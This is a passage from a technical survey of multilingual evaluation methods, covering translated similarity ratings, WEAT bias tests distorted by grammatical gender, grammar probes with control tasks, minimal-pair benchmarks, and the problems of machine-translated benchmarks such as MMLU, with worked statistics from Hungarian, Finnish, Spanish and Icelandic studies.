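Stringham and Izbicki reply that missing entries lower every score for a language equally, so they don't affect which settings score best. This is true for items with no translation. But one setting they varied, the number of times a word must occur to enter the vocabulary, changes how many of the other items the program can answer.

Old Gujarati has the second-highest Topk score of all 16 languages, although its corpus contains only 1,813 words of text and 1,140 different words. The chosen embedding kept only words that occur at least five times, and at most 168 words can occur that often in this corpus. In such a small vocabulary, a neighbour is more likely to belong to the right category by chance. Choosing the best of 100 attempts adds to the risk that the score reflects luck.

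The results by topic are more encouraging, with European and Semitic languages doing best on biblical figures and Indic languages on Buddhism and Hinduism, as one would expect from their texts. Latin also did well on Buddhism, but almost entirely through general words such as *meditatio*.

### Why similarity ratings do not translate

Another kind of test compares embeddings with human judgments. People rate how closely the words in each pair are related, a program computes the cosine similarity of their vectors, and researchers compare the two rankings of the pairs. They usually report Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The test doesn't require an exact word as the answer, so an inflected form can't displace the expected word.

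Of the two best-known English sets, WordSim-353 has 353 word pairs rated for association of any kind, and SimLex-999 has 999 pairs rated for similarity in a stricter sense. *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017) explains that related but dissimilar words, such as "book" and "read", therefore get a low rating in SimLex-999.

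Translating the pairs and keeping the English ratings saves the work of collecting new ones, but it assumes that speakers of both languages would give the same ratings. *Separated by an Un-common Language* (Leviant and Reichart, 2015) tested this assumption by translating both sets into German, Italian and Russian and recruiting people to rate all four versions. Ratings from different groups working in the same language correlated at 0.81 to 0.90, while ratings from different languages correlated at only 0.62 to 0.75.

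Some of this drop may come from the translation rather than the speakers. Two translators working independently chose different words in 8% to 20% of cases, depending on the language and the set. English "cat" becomes *gatto* or *gatta* in Italian, depending on the animal's sex, and none of the three languages has a single word for both the aircraft and the geometric senses of "plane". Leviant and Reichart dropped "coast" and "shore" because none of the three languages has separate words for them. Either cause is a reason to collect new ratings, because the English ratings no longer fit the words in the test.

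Vulić, Ponti and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-SimLex*, did this on a larger scale, with 1,888 pairs in 12 languages and at least ten native speakers rating every pair from 0 to 6. Their results show how a faithful translation can change the right answer:

| English pair | English | Spanish | Swahili | Welsh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bank – seat | 0 | 5.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| woman – wife | 0.9 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
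| large – big | 5.9 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| wonderful – terrific | 5.3 | 5.4 | 0.9 | 5.7 |

Spanish *banco* means both "bank" and "bench", which explains the first row. The Swahili translation of "terrific" literally means "very big". If the test used English ratings, a Spanish embedding would score lower for correctly placing *banco* near *asiento* ("seat").

Across whole sets, correlations between languages ranged from 0.63 for Mandarin and Swahili to 0.86 for Mandarin and Cantonese. English correlated fairly highly with most languages, partly because all the other versions were translated from English. Two translations can each depart from the original in different ways, and so differ more from each other than from the original.

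New ratings still don't make scores comparable between languages. In French, the average correlation between one rater and the mean of the others was 0.81, but in Russian it was 0.67. An embedding with a correlation of 0.67 would agree with Russian raters about as well as a typical rater does, but much less well than a typical rater does in French. Inflection also affects which vectors the test examines. Vulić and colleagues used infinitives for all Finnish and Russian verbs, although other forms are often more common in ordinary text, so an embedding may have learned a verb's meaning mostly through forms that the test never uses.

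### Yoruba and Twi

In *Massive vs. Curated Embeddings for Low-Resourced Languages*, Alabi, Amponsah-Kaakyire and colleagues (2019) translated WordSim-353 into Yoruba and Twi, a language of Ghana. They kept the English ratings unless the difference in meaning was large. In Twi, they changed the ratings of only two pairs, "soap" with "opera" and "star" with "movies". They left out 79 of the 353 Twi pairs because a word in each became a phrase when translated. "Money" and "currency" are both *sika* in Twi, so pairing them would compare a word with itself.

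Ready-made fastText embeddings trained on Wikipedia had a correlation of 0.14 in both Yoruba and Twi, and 0.67 in English. Adding general web text raised the English figure to 0.78 but lowered the Yoruba figure to 0.07. The Twi vocabulary contained only 935 words, and about 135,000 of the 150,000 words in the larger Yoruba vocabulary were from other languages. Many Yoruba texts also lacked the marks that distinguish words such as *owó* ("money") and *ọwọ́* ("hand").

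Alabi and colleagues trained new embeddings on text they had selected with help from native speakers. The correlation rose to 0.39 in Yoruba and 0.44 in Twi. The best Twi embedding used about 742,000 words, and adding millions of words of noisier text made it worse. Since the test had not changed, these gains must come from the embeddings. This is good evidence that the ready-made embeddings were poor, and shows that a flawed translated test can still detect large differences within a language.

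The remaining gap with English is harder to interpret, because even an embedding that perfectly reproduced Yoruba speakers' judgments would not reach a correlation of 1 with ratings that came mostly from English speakers. In Leviant and Reichart's data, ratings of WordSim pairs in different European languages correlated at only 0.70 to 0.75.

### The WEAT association test

Researchers also use cosine similarity to look for social stereotypes. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan developed for English, compares two sets of target words, such as career and family words, with two sets of attribute words, such as male and female words. Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender*, give the formulas. For a single word w, with male words A and female words B:

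s(w) = average of cos(w, a) over all a in A − average of cos(w, b) over all b in B

For career words X and family words Y:

WEAT = sum of s(x) over all x in X − sum of s(y) over all y in Y

If "office" has an average similarity of 0.30 to the male words and 0.22 to the female words, its s is 0.08. A positive WEAT score means career words are closer to male words than family words are. To check whether the difference could be due to chance, researchers repeatedly shuffle the words between X and Y and see how often the shuffled score is at least as high.

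### How grammatical gender disturbs WEAT

In languages such as Italian, every noun has a gender, and the words around it change to match. "Long" is *lungo* with the masculine noun *viaggio* ("journey") but *lunga* with the feminine noun *gita* ("trip"). Embedding programs learn from these surrounding words, so they place nouns of the same gender closer together. Gonen and colleagues found "journey" among the ten nearest neighbours of "trip" in English, but *viaggio* was not among the ten nearest to *gita* in Italian.

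They measured the effect on 529 pairs of nouns for inanimate things from SimLex-999. In Italian, the average cosine similarity was 0.442 for pairs with the same gender and 0.385 for pairs with different genders, a gap of 0.057. The English translations of the same pairs had a gap of 0.009, so differences in meaning explain little of the Italian gap. In German the gap was 0.076, but the English translations had a gap of 0.043, so more than half of the German gap could reflect meaning rather than gender.

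This clustering makes objects look male or female. Gonen and colleagues measured how far words lean towards "he" or "she", with negative scores meaning female. English "nurse" scored −0.10 and Italian *zuppa* ("soup") scored −0.079. A researcher who interpreted both scores the same way would conclude that Italian speakers stereotype soup as female almost as strongly as English speakers do nurses.

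McCurdy and Serbetçi (2020), in *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings*, ran WEAT on film and television subtitles in four languages, with under three million words in each. They found a reliable link between men and careers in English and Dutch. Dutch nouns have genders, but these do not separate masculine from feminine. In German and Spanish, the career result was not statistically significant, but when the targets were names of objects, masculine nouns were strongly associated with men and feminine nouns with women. The effect size for objects was 1.9 in both languages (the maximum is 2), compared with 0.85 for careers in German.

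The choice of translated words can therefore decide the result. When McCurdy and Serbetçi used only masculine nouns for both career and family, the difference vanished in German and Spanish. When they used only feminine nouns, it came back, and in German it was significant. These comparisons are weak evidence about stereotypes because they used five nouns per group. But they show how easily a translator could change the score without making a mistake.

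Researchers disagree about whether associations between objects and gender are pure error. McCurdy and Serbetçi regard them as a by-product of grammar. The psychologist Lera Boroditsky and her colleagues have argued that grammatical gender influences how speakers think about objects, although a later team failed to replicate one of their experiments. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) notes that a noun's meaning may influence both its gender and the adjectives people use with it, and that earlier work on adjectives did not control for this. Even if Boroditsky is right, an association between soup and women is different from a belief about women's careers, and a single WEAT score combines the two.

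### Corrections for grammatical gender

One correction is to train on dictionary forms, as Döbrössy and colleagues did for Hungarian. When McCurdy and Serbetçi did this, the association between object nouns and gender almost disappeared. The career result also shrank in English, which has no grammatical gender to remove. Their procedure turned "she" into "he", so it may have deleted some of the evidence about men and women that the test is meant to measure.

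Gonen and colleagues first tried a common English method, which subtracts from each noun's vector its component along the line between "he" and "she". The nouns then looked neutral along that line, but nouns of the same gender were still close together. In Italian, the gap between same-gender and different-gender pairs fell only from 0.057 to 0.049.

Changing the training text worked much better. They kept the nouns and removed gender from the surrounding words, using dictionary forms in German and feminine forms in Italian. The Italian gap fell to 0.013, and the German gap fell to 0.043, the same as in English. This required detailed work on each language. Italian *delle* ("of the", feminine plural) has two masculine counterparts, *dei* and *degli*, and the dictionary software did not link them correctly. Before they fixed such errors, the method removed only 35% of the excess gap in Italian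 and 12% in German.

The correction also slightly improved agreement with human ratings. On WordSim-353, the correlation rose from 0.548 to 0.577 in Italian and from 0.547 to 0.553 in German. Grammatical gender can badly distort a test of stereotypes even when it has little effect on a general test of similarity.

Zhou and colleagues kept grammatical gender in the embeddings and changed the test. For jobs with two forms, such as Spanish *enfermero* (male nurse) and *enfermera* (female nurse), they compare how strongly each form leans towards its own gender:

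bias(w) = | |s(masculine form)| − |s(feminine form)| |

If *enfermero* has an s of 0.10 and *enfermera* has an s of −0.16, the bias is 0.06. In their Spanish embeddings, feminine job words leaned further towards the female side than masculine ones did towards the male side, which they interpret as gender bias. Some of the imbalance may come from grammar, because Spanish speakers also use masculine forms for mixed groups and for people whose sex they don't know, which would bring those forms closer to neutral.

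They also adjusted the embeddings to reduce the imbalance, which fell from 3.69 to 0.31 when summed over 58 Spanish jobs. The correlation with human similarity ratings hardly changed. The low score is not independent evidence that the adjustment worked, because the adjustment moves the two forms of each job until they are equally far from a midpoint, which is almost what the test measures.

The modified test differs from the English one, so its scores can't be compared with English WEAT scores. Zhou and colleagues did compare how jobs rank by gender bias in English and Spanish, and found a correlation of 0.45. "Nurse" and "mathematician" leaned the same way in both languages, but "chef" did not. An English result gives some indication of which jobs will show bias in Spanish, but it is a poor substitute for testing Spanish. The method also leaves out jobs with only one form, such as French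 *médecin* ("doctor"), and Zhou and colleagues developed it for languages with two genders. *Grammatical Gender, Neo-Whorfianism, and Word Embeddings* (2019) notes that Bantu languages can have tens of noun classes. Finnish has no grammatical gender, and its pronoun *hän* means both "he" and "she", so even the lists of male and female words need changing.

These difficulties also affect newer systems. *Beyond Content* (2025) reports that the grammatical gender of a noun in a prompt changes the proportion of men and women in AI-generated images, in German, Russian, Italian, French and Spanish. In most examples, the proportion shifted toward the noun's gender, but in some, a feminine noun led to fewer women than a gender-neutral prompt did. A correction that assumes the shift always matches the noun's gender would make those cases worse.

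## Grammar probes and whether test scores predict usefulness

Analogies, neighbour lists and similarity ratings depend on distances between vectors. A grammar probe can find information that those distances don't show. For example, a few of the numbers in a Hungarian noun's vector may indicate its case, even if its nearest neighbours are in other cases.

### How to build a grammar probe

A grammar probe learns to predict a grammatical label, such as "plural" or "past tense", from a model's vectors. Its score is its accuracy on held-out examples. The model stays frozen (its internal settings don't change) while the probe learns, because training the model further could add the information researchers are looking for.

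The simplest classifier is linear. It computes a weighted sum of the vector's numbers for each label and picks the label with the highest sum:

predicted label = the label k with the highest wₖ · h + bₖ

Here h is the vector, and training sets the weights wₖ and the constant bₖ. A multilayer classifier adds a layer of hidden units between the vector and the labels, so it can combine the vector's numbers in more complicated ways.

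A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. *LINSPECTOR* (Şahin, Vania and colleagues, 2019), a collection of probes for 24 languages, reports that 89% of the examples in one Turkish test were positive rather than negated. A classifier that always answers "positive" would score 89% on that test without using the vectors.

### Control tasks

A classifier can also beat the baseline by memorising words. If the vector for "walk" is recognisable, the classifier can learn that this vector goes with "verb", and the score is then weak evidence about grammar. Probes for safety properties such as harmfulness may have the same problem.

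Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. For a test of parts of speech, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. "Dog" might always count as a preposition. The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a classifier can learn them only by memorising words. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

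selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested English vectors from ELMo, a 2018 model that computes a word's vector from the sentence around it.

| Classifier | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

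All three look equally good on the real tags, but the large classifier learned random tags almost as well, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which part of a model looks best. With linear classifiers, ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks as quite unlike natural language tasks. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one tag in a control task, so the best strategy for the control task is pure memorisation. Researchers still use control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds one for part-of-speech tagging, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents selectivity as a check on probes.

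But selectivity is hard to compare between languages. Hewitt and Liang point out that a classifier can't memorise a word it never saw in training, which limits its score on the control task. In Şahin and colleagues' tagging data, 22% of the Finnish test words never occurred in the training text, compared with 5% of the Spanish ones. A classifier that memorised every training word would score about 78% on a Finnish control task and 95% on a Spanish one, apart from lucky guesses. If it scored 97% on the real tags in both languages, its selectivity would be 19 points in Finnish and 2 in Spanish. Most of that gap would come from the difference in how many test words were new, so it would not show that the Finnish vectors contain more grammar.

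### What an English set of probes leaves out

*Universal and Independent* (2022) lists the ten probing tasks in SentEval, the best-known English collection. They include sentence length, word order, the tense of the main verb and whether its subject is singular or plural. None tests a noun's case or possessor, because English nouns have no case endings apart from the possessive "'s" and English expresses possession with separate words such as "my". The tasks also omit the person and gender that a verb shares with its subject.

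Translating every SentEval sentence into Turkish would still not test most of Turkish grammar. Şahin and colleagues give the example *katılamayanlardan*, "one of those who cannot participate", in which endings for "cannot", "who", the plural and "from" follow the verb stem. An English probe for word order would miss the information in these endings because it is all inside a single word.

*LINSPECTOR* has 15 probes, and each language gets the ones that suit its grammar. There are probes for case in Finnish, gender in Russian, and possession and negation in Turkish. Other probes cover how many grammatical features a word has, or which feature differs between two words. Each probe has 7,000 words for training, 2,000 for tuning and 1,000 for the final score. *IndicSentEval* (2024) covers six South Asian languages, including Hindi and Telugu. It keeps five SentEval tasks and adds three on the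 gender, person and number of the verb.

Even a probe for the right feature can give a misleading score if it leaves out the difficult words. Şahin and colleagues took their main tests from a dictionary and removed ambiguous forms, which are common in German because many words look the same in several cases. On the dictionary test of German case, which covered only words whose form shows their case, ELMo vectors for isolated words reached 94%. On words from real sentences, with the ambiguous ones left in, they reached 53%. Letting ELMo use the whole sentence raised this to 81%.

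Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues (2023), in *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models*, kept ambiguous forms and always presented the word in a sentence. They built 247 tasks in 42 languages and tested two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa. A typical English item asks for the tense of "read" in "I read your letter yesterday", which only "yesterday" makes clear. The task with the most options is identifying the case of Hungarian nouns, with 18 cases. Probes on both models outperformed a network that processed the sentence letter by letter and had not first been trained on a large text collection, so the models' training had added useful information.

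This collection covers only case, gender, number and tense, so Turkish possession is again missing, and 11 languages were left out for lack of labelled text. Rich inflection also complicates the measurement. mBERT's tokeniser split the tested words into 3.1 pieces on average, compared with 1.9 for all words in the data. Researchers have to decide which piece's activations should represent the word, a choice that seldom matters for a short English word.

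All these teams trained a new classifier for each language. Shapiro, Paullada and Steinert-Threlkeld (2021), in *A multilabel approach to morphosyntactic probing*, came closer to reusing an English probe unchanged. They trained probes on mBERT activations in seven languages, including Finnish and Turkish, and applied them without retraining to six others, including Arabic and Yoruba. The probes recognised nouns well in the new languages but not adjectives. So whether a probe transfers may depend on the property it tests, even with the same model and languages.

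### Pairs of correct and incorrect sentences

Another kind of grammar test needs no classifier. It compares the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "The boys walk" and "The boys walks". The model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, and random guessing would score 50%. The English collection BLiMP has 67 types of pair with 1,000 examples each, according to *RuBLiMP* (2024), which describes a Russian counterpart.

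Copying an English pair into another language can produce two correct sentences. In Turkish, "the boys are walking" can be *oğlanlar yürüyorlar*, with a plural verb, or *oğlanlar yürüyor*, with a singular one. Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues note in *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025) that the singular is the more common of the two, so a model with excellent Turkish would fail an English-style item.

They avoided such items by checking real text first. In sentences where a plural subject comes before the verb, the verb was plural 98.9% of the time in Dutch but only 16.1% in Turkish. Their program takes sentences from collections with grammatical labels and swaps one word for another of its inflected forms, but only if a check of this kind shows that the new form would be a mistake. It then balances the results. This produced more than 128,000 pairs in 101 languages.

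Jumelet and colleagues tested 42 models and found that scores depended strongly on a model's size and on how much of its training text was in the language being tested. The later training that turns a model into an assistant sometimes lowered scores.

The benchmark covers many languages, but its pairs test only whether a verb or participle agrees with its subject. It therefore can't include Yoruba, whose verbs have the same form for every subject. The pairs may also be too easy to tell good models apart. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) calls the benchmark "fairly simple" because models with only 125 million parameters, tiny by current standards, average 95.8% on European languages.

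A high score on agreement also doesn't guarantee a high score on other grammar. *BLiMPPI* (2026) tests polarity items, words like "ever" that normally need a negative or a question nearby. Six models averaged 87.5% on Greek polarity pairs and 98.6% on Greek agreement. In Armenian they averaged 73.4% and 91.8%, but the polarity average is based on only 42 pairs. One model, EuroLLM 9B, scored 14.3% on those pairs, which is so far below chance that something other than grammar probably influenced the result, perhaps how common the competing words are.

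### Which probes predict performance on real tasks

Researchers often use a probe as an easier substitute for testing embeddings on an extrinsic task. This is reasonable only if embeddings that do well on the probe also do well on the task. Şahin and colleagues checked this for five kinds of embedding in Finnish, Turkish, German, Russian and Spanish. Their tasks were labelling parts of speech, parsing sentences, recognising names, finding who did what to whom and, in every language except Finnish, judging whether one sentence follows from another.

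They found that many probes correlated strongly with the grammatical tasks, especially in Finnish and to a lesser extent in Turkish. In German and Russian, fewer did. Spanish had no clear pattern. Two of their probes show the contrast, with the rank of each embedding in brackets:

| Embedding | Finnish case probe | Finnish part-of-speech tagging | Spanish gender probe | Spanish part-of-speech tagging |
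|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, words in isolation | 96.7% (1) | 96.6% (1) | 99.8% (1) | 97.4% (1) |
| fastText | 86.6% (2) | 92.6% (2) | 98.8% (2) | 96.5% (3) |
| GloVe on word pieces | 83.4% (3) | 89.9% (3) | 98.0% (3) | 95.7% (5) |
| word2vec | 59.9% (4) | 89.9% (4) | 74.5% (4) | 96.6% (2) |
| MUSE | 49.3% (5) | 89.6% (5) | 67.0% (5) | 96.1% (4) |

The Spearman correlation is 1 for Finnish, where the rankings are identical, and 0.5 for the two Spanish columns. Şahin and colleagues explain that a Finnish word carries more grammatical information than a Spanish one, so a test of single words covers more of what a tagger needs.

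Missing words are another likely cause. Word2vec and MUSE used one shared vector for all the rare forms they lacked. MUSE lacked at least 48% of the words in each Spanish probe but only 2.7% of those in the training text for Spanish parsing, so the missing words greatly lowered its probe scores but hardly affected its parsing. The Spanish probes were also less varied, because their source dictionary contained only inflected verbs, while the Finnish one also had nouns and adjectives.

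The Finnish evidence is weaker than the number of correlations suggests. The probes for case, mood, number, person, tense and voice all put the five embeddings in the same order, so they amount to one comparison. With only five embeddings, chance also has a large effect on the correlations. The correlation between the case probe and finding who did what to whom is 0.7, and about one in nine random orderings would give a correlation at least that high. Şahin and colleagues accepted p-values of 0.1, and 0.2 for some languages, instead of the usual 0.05. Russian is also morphologically rich, yet its correlations were weaker. The study supports using these probes for Finnish grammar tasks, but it can't establish that they predict better in morphologically rich languages than in English, which was not among the five languages tested.

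They also tracked a Finnish program as it learned to identify who did what to whom. As its score rose from 30 to 58 out of 100, its probe scores for case, mood, person and voice improved. Its probe score for grammatical number did not, even though that score had correlated with task performance across embeddings. A correlation across embeddings therefore doesn't prove that a program uses the feature.

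A probe's design can matter as much as the language. *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages* (2020) reports that rankings changed with choices such as the classifier and the amount of training data, and that results were at best partly stable even in English.

### A worked example from Hungarian

Analogy scores can be checked the same way. In *A Comparative Analysis of Static Word Embeddings for Hungarian*, Máté Gedeon tested ten sets of word vectors on Makrai's analogy questions and on two real tasks, recognising names and tagging parts of speech. FastText, the EFNILEX project's word2vec vectors and HuSpaCy are ordinary word embeddings. The other seven sets come from ELMo, the Hungarian model huBERT and the multilingual XLM-R, all of which normally use context. Gedeon obtained one vector per word from huBERT and XLM-R in three ways: entering the word alone, averaging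 over sentences that contain it, and using X2Static, which trains new word vectors with the larger model as a teacher.

FastText had the best analogy scores by a wide margin, with 71% correct and a mean reciprocal rank of 0.77. Mean reciprocal rank gives partial credit, with 1 point if the expected word comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on down to tenth place. ELMo got only 18% of the analogies right but came first on both real tasks. Three embeddings tie at 18%, so the table gives each the average of ranks 6, 7 and 8. The table uses results from the largest of the seven taggers.

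| Embedding | Analogies (rank) | Name recognition (rank) | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastText | 71% (1) | 96.78% (8) | 49 |
| huBERT, X2Static | 49% (2) | 97.49% (2) | 0 |
| EFNILEX | 39% (3) | 96.80% (7) | 16 |
| HuSpaCy | 38% (4) | 97.13% (5) | 1 |
| XLM-R, X2Static | 37% (5) | 97.44% (3) | 4 |
| ELMo | 18% (7) | 97.62% (1) | 36 |
| huBERT, averaged | 18% (7) | 97.01% (6) | 1 |
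| XLM-R, averaged | 18% (7) | 95.68% (9) | 4 |
| huBERT, word alone | 17% (9) | 97.38% (4) | 25 |
| XLM-R, word alone | 1% (10) | 95.37% (10) | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 136. With n = 10 embeddings, Spearman's correlation is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × 136 / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 816 / 990 ≈ 0.18

An exact correction for the ties lowers the correlation to 0.17. The corrected correlation between analogies and part-of-speech tagging is 0.31. The two real tasks correlate with each other at 0.94, so each predicts the other far better than the analogy test does.

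Even the 0.17 correlation depends on one embedding, the XLM-R vectors for isolated words, which came last on both tests. Without it, the correlation is −0.15. The estimate is also imprecise because there are only ten embeddings, and its approximate 95% confidence interval runs from −0.5 to 0.7. Six of the ten come from only two models. The name recognition scores are very close together too, partly because most words are not names and are easy to label as non-names.

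The mixture of analogy questions explains some of the mismatch. ELMo and FastText both had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.82 on the past tense, but on world capitals ELMo scored 0.03 and FastText scored 0.83. A program can recognise "Helsinki" as a name without linking it to Finland. If all 14 categories count equally, whatever their size, the correlation rises to 0.33 for name recognition and 0.52 for part-of-speech tagging.

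Gedeon kept only the 256,808 words that all the embeddings shared, so that missing words would not lower any embedding's score. This left only 5,995 (43.8%) of the 13,695 questions about the world's capitals, mostly because the shared vocabulary lacked the capitals of smaller countries. These questions still make up 45% of the remaining test. The 71% therefore applies to the better-known places, and the smaller vocabulary may also have removed some of the inflected Hungarian forms that could have been chosen instead of the right answer.

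The weak link between analogy scores and performance on real tasks appears in English as well as Hungarian. Şahin and colleagues report that Rogers, Ananthakrishna and Rumshisky found low correlations in English between analogy or similarity scores and performance on tasks that label words in a text. Scores on tests of word structure correlated well with performance on those tasks, even though English has little inflection.

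### Bias scores and biased behaviour

A bias score such as WEAT raises the same problem, since an auditor usually wants to know whether an application will treat people unfairly. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared WEAT scores with the behaviour of finished programs in English and Spanish. The programs used word2vec or fastText embeddings either to work out which person a pronoun refers to or to detect hate speech. The researchers measured how much each program's errors differed between groups, such as men and women. These differences did not correlate with WEAT scores, so an embedding with a low score could still lead to a biased program.

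A mismatch between the tests may partly explain the result. If WEAT uses career words while the application test uses names of jobs, the two may be measuring different biases. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with WEAT word lists taken from the application tests. The correlations became moderate to high for pronouns but stayed close to zero for hate speech. The study still advises against replacing the pronoun test with WEAT, which might underestimate the bias.

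*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) reached a compatible result. An earlier experiment had found a strong correlation between the intrinsic measure and the application test when both used the same dataset, but the correlation disappeared when the intrinsic measure used a different one. The r² was 0.025, so one measure accounted for only 2.5% of the variation in the other. Translation can easily cause this kind of mismatch between datasets. If a translator replaces a job title in the WEAT list with a more natural Spanish word but the application test uses another, a correlation that held in English may not hold in Spanish.

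## Translated benchmarks of capability and bias

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers. One of the best known, MMLU, has 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to American history. The questions are in English, and researchers who want to test a model in Icelandic or Telugu often translate them by machine. Translation can garble a question, make it harder or easier, or give away the answer through grammar. Questions about American history also still require knowledge of American history, even when they are translated perfectly.

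### Wording errors

The EU20 collection contains five English benchmarks translated into 20 other European languages with DeepL. In *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks*, Thellmann, Stadler and Färber (2026) had three language models mark translation errors in the collection. They counted a question as clean if at least two of the models found no error.

| Benchmark | Task | Clean questions |
|---|---|---|
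| ARC | School science questions | 72.6% |
| MMLU | Exam questions | 66.3% |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 65.2% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 56.7% |
| HellaSwag | Choosing the most plausible ending for a short description | 19.3% |

Most of the errors were mistranslations, and the models rated about three quarters or more of these as serious enough to damage the meaning. The differences between benchmarks were larger than those between languages. HellaSwag has the longest texts, and its answer options are often sentence fragments. DeepL sometimes returned nothing for an option, so 327 of the 10,042 HellaSwag questions have an empty answer option in at least one language. If the empty option is the correct one, understanding the question doesn't help a model choose it.

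Thellmann and colleagues also found a problem with the few solved examples that testers often show a model before each question. For ARC, the English examples match the question's difficulty level, but the translated ones mix easy and hard levels. Part of any gap in scores between English and other languages could therefore come from the examples.

Human reviewers judged Icelandic benchmarks more harshly. For *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) had three people trained in Icelandic linguistics label samples of questions as valid, flawed or severely flawed. The reviewers found no valid questions among 250 from a machine-translated HellaSwag, and under 10% were valid in a sample of only 28 from MMLU. In two machine translations of ARC, 20% and 55% of the sampled questions were valid. The sample from WinoGrande, a reasoning test that people had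 translated and adapted to Iceland, had no severely flawed questions.

These figures can't be used as the share of sound questions in the formula *p* × *v* from the first section because, as Ingimundarson and colleagues point out, a model may still make sense of a poor translation and answer correctly. The Icelandic in the translated HellaSwag is bad and none of its questions are valid, but scores on it are not necessarily all meaningless.

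Benchmarks described as human-translated can also contain translation errors. According to the Belebele paper, fluent speakers translated the reading-comprehension benchmark without machine translation. But in one Icelandic question, the correct answer, "Turkey", is translated as *kalkúnn*, which means the bird, while the other options are all countries and other political entities. Ingimundarson and colleagues suspect that the translators used machine translation. A model that associates *kalkúnn* with the English word might get this question right more easily than an Icelander who knows no English.

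### Answer options that give the answer away

A translation can be correct word by word and still spoil a question. In an invented example, a model has to complete "My sister won the race and felt ___" with "proud" or "disappointed". Both adjectives change with the person's gender in Spanish, so "proud" is *orgullosa* for a woman and *orgulloso* for a man. If the translated options are *orgullosa* and *decepcionado*, only the correct one matches the gender of "my sister", and a model can choose it without understanding the sentence. If they are *orgulloso* and *decepcionada*, only the wrong one matches.

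Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev (2026), in *Recovered in Translation*, warn of this problem in MMLU, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. One cause is that many projects translate questions and options separately, so the translation program can't determine whom an adjective describes. The paper's program translates the two together, produces several candidate translations and has a language model rank them. Because such models tend to rank a candidate higher when it is listed first, the program repeats the ranking until each candidate has appeared in every position.

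Whether a leak of this kind raises or lowers a model's score depends on how often the grammar favours the right option. Evaluators could estimate the effect by comparing scores on questions with matching and mismatched endings. English has almost no such endings on adjectives, so checking the original questions wouldn't reveal the problem.

### Questions that depend on American knowledge

*Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) had 200 annotators review 2,850 questions from the English MMLU, 50 per subject. It classed a question as culturally sensitive if at least half of its annotators thought answering it required knowledge of a particular culture, region or English dialect. By this definition, 792 questions (28%) were culturally sensitive.

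The paper's introduction describes these 28% as requiring knowledge of Western cultures, but the figure covers every culture and region. Of the culturally sensitive questions tagged with a single region, 84.9% concerned North America (64.5%) or Europe (20.4%). The 28% also gives every subject equal weight, because the sample took 50 questions from each regardless of its size, so the share for MMLU as a whole could be higher or lower.

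The annotators marked 68% of the humanities questions as culturally sensitive, but only about 2% (23 of 950) of those in science, technology and mathematics. They marked every question in the Moral Scenarios subject because the instructions ask for a judgment by moral standards in the United States. A translator can't remove this dependence without replacing the question. A translated question about American law may still be useful for a Telugu speaker studying that subject, but it provides little evidence of how well a model would answer questions about law in Hyderabad.

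Singh and colleagues also tested whether cultural content changes how models rank. They ranked 14 models on all 2,850 questions, then separately on the culturally sensitive questions and on the rest. Compared with the full ranking, the culturally sensitive questions produced an average of 5.7 rank changes per language, and the other questions produced 3.4.

Some of this difference would arise even if culture had no effect. The other questions make up 72% of the full set, so a ranking based on them is bound to resemble the full ranking. Scores from 792 questions are also less precise than scores from 2,058. The two sets differ in subject matter too, with humanities questions making up 56% of the culturally sensitive set and 10% of the rest. A fairer comparison would use random sets of 792 questions with the same mix of subjects as the culturally sensitive set.

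### The translations behind a multilingual MMLU score

Developers and researchers use several translations of MMLU, and scores from different ones are not interchangeable.

| Version | Languages besides English | Who translated it |
|---|---|---|
| Okapi | 26 | ChatGPT |
| MMMLU, from OpenAI | 14 | Professional translators |
| Global MMLU | 41 | Professionals translated or edited 14 languages, volunteers edited parts of 11, and Google Translate alone produced 16 |

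OpenAI's safety and performance report for its o1 model describes MMMLU, which covers 14 languages: Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish, Swahili and Yoruba. An average score on MMMLU includes two languages with little training text, Swahili and Yoruba, but not Finnish, Hungarian, Turkish or Telugu. Professional translation reduces wording errors but does not remove the American content.

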